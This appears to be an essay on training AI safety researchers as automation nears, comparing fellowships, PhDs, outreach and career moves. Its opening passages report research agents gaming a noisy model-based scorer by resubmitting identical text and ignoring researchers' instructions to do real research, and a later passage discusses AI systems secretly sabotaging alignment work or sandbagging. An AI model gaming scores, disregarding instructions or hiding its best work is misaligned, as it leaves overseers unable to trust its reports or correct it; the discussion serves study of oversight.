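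The third task was to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers have been adopting Claude's opinions. A language model scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed, because the agents had worked out that the scores were noisy and were resubmitting the same text until it scored high. The researchers told the agents to do proper research, but the agents kept following their original instruction to maximise the score.

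The researchers later repeated this run with a different Claude model, and the person in charge dismissed it as worthless, which was also wrong. The transcripts showed periods of real work. In one, an agent that had restarted with a fresh memory began collecting data from a research forum, but it went back to trying to raise its score as soon as it lost first place on the leaderboard.

The runs cover three tasks at one organisation, and a model can lie when researchers ask what it is doing. A careful checker would compare what agents say about their work with what they submit, which is harder to fake. Even so, the runs are the best evidence here on what human checking involves. Researchers who knew the subject were still wrong in both directions. A procedure for looking inside the run did help, and a newcomer could probably learn to use one in weeks.

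### Could newcomers do the checking?

If a person takes 15 minutes to check each finding, a 16-hour AI run that produces 200 findings would take 50 hours to check, more than a working week. A single group of agents running continuously would keep about 13 people checking full time. The field doesn't have enough senior researchers for this, so it would have to use newcomers, use AI, or leave most of the findings unchecked.

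AI will probably do the routine part of checking. In Arcadia Impact's runs, a model already rates the agents' aims, and a model can spot near-identical submissions more cheaply than a person can. An agent could also write instructions for its method, which a second agent would carry out without seeing anything else. A person could then understand the method by reading the instructions. This would make checking easier for newcomers, but it would also let one expert check far more.

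People are most likely to be needed for the cases that AI checkers miss and for deciding whether the checks are any good. Experience should help with both, though perhaps less than one would expect, since experts failed to predict the insecure-code result, for example. It may also help to have checkers who think differently from one another, because a shared mistake can undermine a whole body of research. Newcomers would add little variety if they had all learned from the same few mentors and the same AI tutor.

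Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could settle much of this. They would test whether various kinds of help improve non-experts' judgment on tasks that only experts can judge easily, using the experts' answers as the standard. They would also have non-experts work with agents on research problems solved too recently for the models to have learned the answers, and vary how the teams are organised. In another experiment, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would use AI to look for them.

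A training programme could run the last of these as both a test and a course. It could give the same papers to experts, fellows finishing their training and complete beginners, all with AI help, and to an AI checker working alone. If the fellows found more errors than the AI alone, they would be above the skill bar for this task. If they found more than the beginners, the training would probably have helped. If only the experts beat the AI, the field would do better to spend its money on keeping experts. Because the organisers know where the errors are, fellows would also learn immediately what they had missed, which rarely happens with real safety assessments.

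Until someone runs such a test, the case for using newcomers as checkers rests on a plausible guess. Work on hard-to-supervise tasks much more clearly supports keeping experienced people. It supports training newcomers mainly as a way to have enough experienced people later, so the case for training them depends on how much time is left.

### Insurance against late or untrustworthy automation

Nobody can be sure that automation will come soon. Toner, Beers and colleagues, in *When AI Builds AI*, report that some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is on the way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Training people now guards against the risk that the second group is right and the field, having stopped training people, is short of experienced researchers for years.

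To estimate what the insurance is worth, suppose the field pauses recruiting for two years to see whether automation arrives. In the slow case, a recruit with a three-year lag who starts now can expect to do 5.0 years of research by the end of 2036. One who starts two years later can expect to do 3.4, so the field loses 1.6 years of research per recruit. In the fast case, the pause has no benefit, because training the recruit still brings a small net gain.

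If half of the recruits in the fast case never contributed, the pause would save 0.2 newcomer-years per recruit. The fast case would then have to be about eight times as likely as the slow case for the pause to be worthwhile. These figures leave out the cost of rebuilding closed programmes and finding new mentors for them. They also leave out what recruits lose if their training turns out to be useless, which someone choosing a career should count even if a funder doesn't.

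Automation could also arrive on time but prove untrustworthy. Carlsmith considers whether AI systems able to do excellent alignment research might secretly sabotage it or hold back their best work. If developers found evidence of this, they would need people who had learned to do research without much AI help, because only they could carry on without those systems or at least check their work from scratch. Newcomers who let AI write all of their code would be poorly prepared for this role, even if they were more productive in the meantime.

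A few hundred researchers who could rebuild an important experiment by hand might be enough for this kind of insurance, and many of the people who can do so already work in the field. The need for insurance is a good reason to maintain their skills and replace those who leave, but a weaker reason to keep expanding the field.

### When to stop training for research

In 2025, a LessWrong user asked when humans should stop pursuing technical careers in AI safety. Even after AI becomes better than people at every part of the research, people can still help if computing power is scarce, by doing tasks that would otherwise take up the AI's time. But their work is then worth only what it would cost to have the AI do it. Anthropic's agents cost a few dollars an hour to run, and work worth that little would rarely justify years of training.

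It would be more useful to watch for changes in what people add to AI's work. One warning sign would be if, in a fair comparison, trained fellows working with AI did no better than the AI alone, both at running experiments and at choosing projects or finding planted errors. Another would be if experienced researchers regularly adopted evaluations that AI had designed from scratch. A third would be if mentors no longer wanted fellows, even those funded by somebody else, because explaining a project to a fellow took longer than having an agent do it.

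The first sign may already have appeared in routine experiments on well-studied faults, where even experienced people's ideas did not measurably help Anthropic's agents. METR's experience suggests that the second sign had not yet appeared in designing evaluations from scratch. The third should appear among beginners first, and employers' reluctance to hire people who need supervision may be an early form of it.

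A newcomer shouldn't wait for all of these signs, because by then it would be too late to choose differently. Someone with three years of training ahead needs to know whether people will still contribute something in three years. They should look at how quickly AI is catching up with people at the work they hope to do, and choose another kind of work if AI seems likely to catch up before they finish training. An experienced researcher can carry on until AI has caught up.

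## Which ways into the field still make sense?

Mentored fellowships and direct moves from other technical careers make sense whether AI automates alignment research early or late, because both can lead to useful work within about a year. A PhD is a good bet if automation comes late, but if it comes early, a PhD is reasonable only for students who do safety research long before they graduate. Nearly all the benefit of recruiting school pupils depends on automation coming late. Advisers disagree about these routes partly because they disagree about which automation date a newcomer should plan for.

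### Choosing a date to plan for

In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, a LessWrong user proposed an exercise. Newcomers write down how likely they think it is that AGI will arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and make the best plan they can for each date as if they were certain of it. They estimate how much each plan would reduce the chance of catastrophe, multiply that by the likelihood of its date, and follow the plan with the highest result. (Argmax is the mathematical name for the option that gives the highest value.)

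The author was reacting to newcomers who decide that AGI is near and drop their other plans for projects that would produce results quickly, often without the skills to make much difference in so little time. But if AGI comes early, there will be fewer people to do the work, and the author thought one researcher in a field of 300 would be more useful than one in a field of 1,500.

The exercise is flawed because it counts each plan's benefits only if AGI arrives on the date the plan assumes. Suppose a graduate thinks AGI is equally likely to come early or late. Starting research now would do 2 units of good if AGI comes early and 5 if it comes late. Doing a PhD first would do none if AGI comes early and 6 if it comes late. The exercise scores starting now at 1 (half of 2) and the PhD at 3 (half of 6), so the graduate chooses the PhD. But counting both dates, starting now does 3.5 units of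 good on average, while the PhD still does 3. One reader suggested a better method, estimating what a plan would achieve in each period and revising the plan if AGI had not arrived by the end of that period.

Readers also objected that newcomers underrate what they could do in a short time, particularly outside research, in governance or outreach. A few people had made useful research contributions in their first year, though they generally already knew some machine learning. The objection matters because the result of the exercise depends heavily on how much people expect to achieve early on. Someone who expects to achieve nothing by an early date will always plan for a later one, and so will never find out whether that expectation was right.

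Benjamin Todd took a middle position in a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours. He described three scenarios. In the first, AI companies build an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030. In the second, bottlenecks and slower growth in computing power delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop working and progress stalls, perhaps for decades.

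Work may matter most in the earliest scenario, because the world would be least prepared, but most people could do more in the later one. Todd guessed that someone who had spent ten years rising to an influential government job could help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. Weighing both considerations, Todd advised people to plan for a date slightly later than the earliest scenario.

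Todd described the best year to aim for as the point where a person's rising ability crosses the falling value of each year's work. More exactly, aiming for a later year helps as long as ability grows faster than that value falls. If each year's work is worth 20% less than the previous year's, a student who improves 40% a year gains 12% by aiming a year later (1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12), while an established researcher who improves 5% a year loses 16%. Todd accordingly told younger people to focus on the second scenario and said established people could focus on the first.

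### The routes compared

The table uses the earlier fast and slow cases, in which automation takes an average of 2.3 and 18.8 years, respectively. The lags are rough assumptions, and the slow-case figures do not cap career length.

| Route | Person | Lag | Fast case: expected years of research | Slow case: expected years of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School outreach | A 16- or 17-year-old who finishes a degree, then does a fellowship | 6 years | 0.16 | 13.6 |
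| University group | A first-year student who does the same | 4.5 years | 0.31 | 14.8 |
| PhD | A student who contributes only after graduating | 5.5 years | 0.20 | 14.0 |
| PhD | A student who contributes from the third year | 2 years | 0.93 | 16.9 |
| Fellowship | Someone who already has strong technical skills | 1 year | 1.45 | 17.8 |
| Direct move | An experienced engineer | 3 months | 2.0 | 18.5 |

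### School outreach and university groups

The school pupil has a 7% chance of finishing before automation in the fast case and a 73% chance in the slow one. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* said that recruits often become useful within a year, but thought short timelines counted somewhat against work with high school students. Another commenter replied that some high school students become useful just as quickly. Such pupils are probably exceptional, and a programme designed to find them will also spend money on many others.

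University students can shorten their lag by starting before they graduate. If the first-year student in the table took time off and was ready after 18 months, their expected research would rise from 0.31 to 1.16 years in the fast case. In the slow case it would rise by only 17%, which might not make up for a worse education. One of Asya Bergal's examples is a student who joined an AI safety reading group at Harvard and won a MATS place at Redwood Research, a non-profit that does technical safety research. The student then took time off college and has worked at Redwood since.

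Groups like Harvard's are central to Bergal's case for capacity-building. The multiplier argument works only if recruiters can change people's career choices. Bergal's main evidence that they can is the 2023 survey mentioned earlier, which asked 329 people for their top four influences without giving them a list to choose from. 60% named something that Bergal's team was funding. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%).

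This is good evidence that programmes can change careers, but much weaker evidence for recruiting students now. The people in the survey had time to train. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, in the first week of university in 2015. Hobbhahn took degrees in cognitive science and computer science, moved to machine learning, and founded Apollo Research after a MATS fellowship in early 2023. A student starting today who also needed about seven years would have a 4% chance of finishing before automation in the fast case and a 68% chance in the slow one.

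Earlier recruits also faced less competition. Another student Bergal describes met a researcher at a retreat in 2022. The researcher offered the student a job teaching at a machine-learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material, and that job led to an internship at Redwood. MATS now turns down most of its applicants, so a student whom a university group recruits today may take a place that someone almost as good would have filled.

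However, the survey may understate what newer and faster programmes can do. Only six respondents named MATS, which was less than two years old at the start of 2023. People recruited since then would probably give fellowships more of the credit.

Bergal remains enthusiastic about capacity-building. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team has 11 staff, a third of its grantmakers on AI. Bergal thinks many of the people organisations such as Apollo, METR and Redwood are now hiring could found or help lead a capacity-building organisation, and would do more good that way. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, was unsure how many of them had the ability but said those who did should strongly consider it. In 2021, Bergal judged capacity-building to be several times, perhaps ten times, as valuable as funding technical research. The difference looks smaller now because there are better technical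 projects to fund.

Early automation would make the difference even smaller. Suppose a researcher gives up a year of work to recruit one equally able person. If the recruit has a one-year lag, they add 1.45 years in the fast case, which is more than the researcher gave up. If the recruit has a three-year lag, they add only 0.60 years, and the researcher would have contributed more by continuing to work. In the slow case, recruiting is clearly better with either lag.

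Recruiting could also bring automation closer if the recruits end up making AI more capable. A commenter from MATS reported that its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job, and guessed that training would do no net harm even if it added 100 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. If that guess is even roughly right, this risk is not a serious objection to MATS, but programmes less focused on safety may have a worse ratio.

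### Doing a PhD

In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Adam Gleave, who founded the alignment non-profit FAR.AI, recommends a PhD for people who want to become research leads. Besides the mentoring discussed earlier, a PhD gives students three to five years of nearly guaranteed funding, which is enough to try two or more ambitious, risky research agendas.

Gleave thinks the alternatives to a PhD are usually worse at training research leads. Independent researchers have as much freedom as PhD students but often no mentor. Research engineers are faster than PhD students at learning to run experiments, but they mostly work on other people's ideas. An engineering job can still be a good way to spend the first year or two. Gleave also thinks one at a top safety non-profit probably beats a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety.

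*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by someone who quit a technical AI safety PhD in Germany, makes the opposite case. It argues that most academic papers have no effect outside academia, partly because academics can't see which problems matter inside AI companies. Students also lack the computing power to train frontier models and can't examine the inner workings of the most advanced ones. They are often unhappy, and a PhD takes three to seven years. The essay adds that a PhD isn't essential, since the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees.

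Gleave accepts several of these points, including the effect on mental health, and adds that a PhD trains people to predict whether a project will work but does little to teach them to judge whether the result would matter for safety. For that, Gleave sends students to safety workshops, internships and reading groups. The former student agrees that the freedom to try one's own ideas builds research taste.

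Gleave and the former student mainly disagree about feedback. Gleave's students learn every week which of their ideas look promising. The former student describes people who work alone, see their supervisor perhaps once a week, and wait months or years to learn whether a project succeeded. Their supervisor may not be an expert in their area. Both descriptions are probably accurate for some students, so choosing the right supervisor may matter more than choosing between a PhD and a job. Gleave suggests visiting the lab and asking current students what the supervisor is like as a mentor.

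Lawsen, the former 80,000 Hours adviser, went further, arguing that whether to do a PhD depends much more on personal fit than on timelines. PhDs differ in how much direction the supervisor gives, how closely the group works together and how many classes students take, and students have different preferences about each. Some careers also require a PhD, so skipping it rules them out instead of letting someone start them sooner. As noted earlier, Lawsen also counts the research that students do during a PhD.

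Whether Lawsen is right depends on how much safety research PhD students do before they graduate. If someone who could do either a fellowship or a PhD would start contributing in the third year of the PhD, the PhD is the better choice only if it makes each year of their research about 1.6 times as valuable as it would be after a fellowship in the fast case, or 1.05 times in the slow case. A good or bad supervisor could easily make that much difference, so fit can determine which option is better. If the student would contribute nothing until graduation, the required multiple rises to 7.3 in the fast case and 1.3 in the slow case, so the choice depends heavily on timelines.

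Students can't assume their early research will matter. Gleave warns that a PhD may by default have nothing to do with safety, and Lawsen made a similar point. Lawsen also noted that if AGI comes soon, it will probably come from something like current methods, and academics find it harder than companies to study the most advanced models. The former student often dropped ideas for lack of computing power but called this only a medium-sized problem. Academics can test many ideas on small models, and some work needs less computing power, such as building benchmarks or looking for weaknesses in existing models.

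A student can also leave a PhD program. In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a junior safety researcher urges people without firm plans to apply even if they aren't sure they want a PhD. Applying takes a few days to a few weeks. Many deadlines fall in mid-December for a start the following autumn, so applicants have months to see how AI develops before they decide. In the fast case, somebody who applies this month has a 28% chance of seeing automation arrive before the first day of term, and would then have lost only the time spent applying.

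The same long wait is a drawback for anyone who already wants to start, and one commenter called it "pure dysfunction" on academia's part. An applicant can lose less time by doing a fellowship or a job while waiting.

A PhD is less risky than its length implies because students can leave early, though they don't always do so when they should. Quitting can upset a supervisor and, according to the junior researcher, make things harder for other people in AI safety. Before starting, the former student promised to reconsider partway through, and thinks many unhappy students stay because leaving feels like failure. Someone who leaves after two years also misses much of the slow training in judgement that was Gleave's main reason for recommending a PhD. The option to leave therefore does more to protect students from wasting years than to help them become research leads quickly.

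One reader of the former student's post argued that anyone who wants to do research should do a PhD if they can get one, because it is the easiest research funding to get without already having a doctorate. Students can also join fellowships and training programmes during the PhD. The former student sees another advantage in that a PhD applicant may take the place of someone who didn't care about safety, whereas a safety organisation would probably have hired someone else who did.

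Most of these posts are at least a year or two old, and more recent advice gives AI a larger role. In a June 2026 talk, Anthropic scientist Jascha Sohl-Dickstein told young researchers that AGI might arrive within three years. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), Sohl-Dickstein warned that the usual plan of a PhD, a postdoc and a permanent academic job would then no longer be safe, and that a single prompt might soon produce something better than two years of a researcher's work. Sohl-Dickstein recommended problems that benefit from more computing power, and favoured AI safety and interpretability, among other fields. Sohl-Dickstein uses Claude every day but advises researchers never to let it write their first drafts, because that hands over the thinking too.

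Chu (2026) responded to a warning of this kind in *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever*, arguing that governments and companies will value trustworthy people who can keep up with AI and direct it. Phillip Isola of MIT offers AI students similar reassurance in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026), writing that society will want people who deeply understand each part of a problem even if AI becomes smarter than they are. Students are also free to change direction when the research frontier moves.

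Isola may well be right that people will want human experts, but this does not make a PhD attractive if automation comes early. Isola also thinks becoming an expert will take about as many hours as it used to. If so, a student who starts a PhD in 2027 will still be learning when, according to the early forecasts, AI will be doing most of the research. Chu and Isola make a better case for supporting people already partway through a PhD.

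### Joining a fellowship

In the fast case, the typical fellow can expect to do about seven times as much research as a PhD student who contributes only after graduating. In the slow case, a fellowship's head start matters little, and Gleave's objection to engineering jobs also applies to fellowships. Fellows who work on a mentor's idea may learn how to do research but not how to choose what to research. They can still do a PhD afterwards, and the former PhD student recommends this order because an internship or fellowship can show people what they would need from a PhD, or that they don't need one.

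Getting a place is the main difficulty. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists funded or free programmes for people who don't come through universities or AI labs. Most require neither a PhD nor publications in machine learning. But they accept applications only once or twice a year, for short periods, and many of this winter's programmes had stopped accepting them by October. In the fast case, an applicant who misses one round and waits six months for the next loses about a fifth of their expected research.

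Todd advises people who get no offers to spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, such as at a start-up or in government. That is sensible in Todd's second and third scenarios. In the fast scenario, two extra years of preparation would reduce a fellow's expected research from 1.45 years to 0.60. People who expect early automation might do better to immediately look for other ways to help. Todd says that people can move into operations, communications or policy work within a couple of months, and that many organisations are short of operations staff.

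For the reasons given earlier, fellows who expect early automation should also choose projects that involve designing evaluations over ones that involve only well-specified experiments.

### Moving straight from another career

Established engineers and scientists have the least to lose from early automation because they need little further training. Todd described a way to change careers in a few months. People take a short course on the field, decide what kind of work suits them, and ask staff at organisations they might join how to become a strong candidate within three months. They then apply for many jobs and fellowships, and spend any spare time on a small project to show employers.

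Anthropic (2026) designed its Residency for senior people who want to enter the field. It is open to professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and very senior engineers, and applicants do not need a background in machine learning. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months, and applications for the current round close on 22 November 2026. Residents get a mentor, computing power, time to study, and pay equivalent to $350,000–500,000 a year.

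Anthropic wants senior people from other quantitative fields because it thinks that, as models improve, AI research depends more and more on the ability to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing. These people often have that ability already. If it carries over, they can skip the longest part of the training and learn only the machine learning, which is where AI tutors help most.

It is unclear how well judgement carries over from other fields. Anthropic says that many of its senior researchers began as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers. These examples show that such moves can succeed, but not how long they took or how many people failed. An experienced physicist may be good at spotting a flawed experiment but still not know which experiments matter for AI safety, and a six-week placement leaves little time to learn. Gleave sees the same gap in PhD training.

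Direct moves are also a good choice if automation comes late, though the table exaggerates their advantage in that case. A 55-year-old professor might do research for another ten or fifteen years, while a student could do it for forty. The number of senior scientists willing to change fields is also limited. If automation takes decades, the field will still need to train young people to replace them.

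### What funders, programmes and advisers have changed

Anthropic draws the clearest link between better AI and the people it recruits. It began its Fellows Program in 2024 to develop new research talent and still runs it, but has added two programmes for people who already have expertise. One is the Residency. The other, described in *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, is a four-month fellowship for experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. Applicants need a finished or nearly finished PhD, or equivalent research experience. Fellows use their expertise to build tests of how well Claude reasons about questions with no checkable answer, and environments for training it. If they succeed, Claude will acquire some of the judgement that researchers hoped would keep them useful for longest.

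Other programmes are moving in the same direction. Larkin has recently added M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and a course in Washington for technical people who want to work on policy. A commenter on Bergal's post reported that capacity-building organisations are putting much of their effort into finding policy researchers, managers, operations staff and communicators. Automation may not be the reason, since growing organisations need such people anyway.

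Coefficient Giving has broadened what it funds but still wants to fund work with students. Bergal's list of projects the team would like to see includes programmes for mid-career professionals in the San Francisco Bay Area and workshops for policymakers, journalists and academics. It also includes retreats where students meet people who work in AI safety. Bergal still considers university groups and workshops for young people badly neglected.

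At 80,000 Hours, Todd now recommends much more urgency than ten years ago, when AGI seemed further away. Todd has also moved from mainly building the effective altruism movement to working directly on AI, because the case for the less direct approach weakened as AGI forecasts got earlier.

Funders, programmes and advisers agree that experienced people should move now, and most of the advice favours trying something short before making a long commitment. They disagree about beginners. The commenter who expected half of new entrants to fall permanently behind AI would now put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment, while Bergal would put in more. Coefficient Giving could help settle this by asking in its next survey when people first took AI safety seriously and when they first did useful work. If students recruited since 2024 are becoming useful much faster than Hobbhahn's generation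 did, university groups may be worth funding even if automation comes fairly early. If they still take four or five years, the case for those groups depends almost entirely on automation coming late.
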